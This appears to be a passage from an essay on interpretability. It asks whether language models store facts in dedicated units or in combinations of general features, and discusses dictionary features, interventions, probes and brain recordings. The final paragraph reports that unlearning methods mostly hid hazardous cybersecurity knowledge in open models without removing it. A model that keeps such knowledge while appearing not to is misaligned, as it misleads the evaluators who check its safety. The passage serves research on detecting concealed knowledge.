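These findings best fit accounts in which a model builds up an answer from several more general parts. They fit neither extreme in the old debate about the brain, because a fact doesn't have its own neuron, but the neurons it depends on are still meaningful individually. The evidence only covers recalling facts, however, and a model could still have a single direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that many neurons take as input when the model recalls facts about it.

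### What follows from finding a narrow feature, or from not finding one

How much should finding a narrow feature change one's view of local storage? By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of local storage against a combination of general features by

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow feature found} \mid \text{local storage})}{P(\text{narrow feature found} \mid \text{combination})}$$

Suppose a large dictionary would find a bridge feature 90% of the time if the model had a dedicated unit for the bridge, and 75% of the time if the model combined general features. Finding the feature would then only move even odds to 6 to 5 in favor of a dedicated unit. The 75% is invented, but there is good reason to think the true figure is high, because the sparsity penalty rewards a dictionary for merging general directions that often occur together. A narrow neuron is stronger evidence because no dictionary created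 it, but the sampling argument still applies to what else the neuron responds to.

Interventions can distinguish the accounts better than detection can. Suppose a researcher removed the "in New York state" feature from a model's activations. If the model could still answer questions about New York City but not about Buffalo, it would seem to represent New York City separately. If it could no longer answer questions about either city, that would support the combination account.

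A model can also represent concepts for which a dictionary has no feature, as with the London boroughs. Templeton and colleagues note that even the reconstructed activations may contain information about such a concept, because several related features can together specify it. One can check this by comparing linear probes on the original activations and on the reconstructions, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful intent. If both probes work, the dictionary has kept the information in a combination of features. If only the probe on the original activations works, the dictionary has lost it. If neither works, the model may still represent the concept in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

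Brain recordings have the same problem. Rey and colleagues describe a neuron that responded selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal but produced only 1% of the electrical spikes recorded by its electrode. Its response was invisible in the combined signal and appeared only when the researchers separated its spikes from those of neighbouring cells.

A model's failure to answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. In work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. To show that a model doesn't know something, a researcher would therefore have to check the model's activations as well as its answers, using more than one method.
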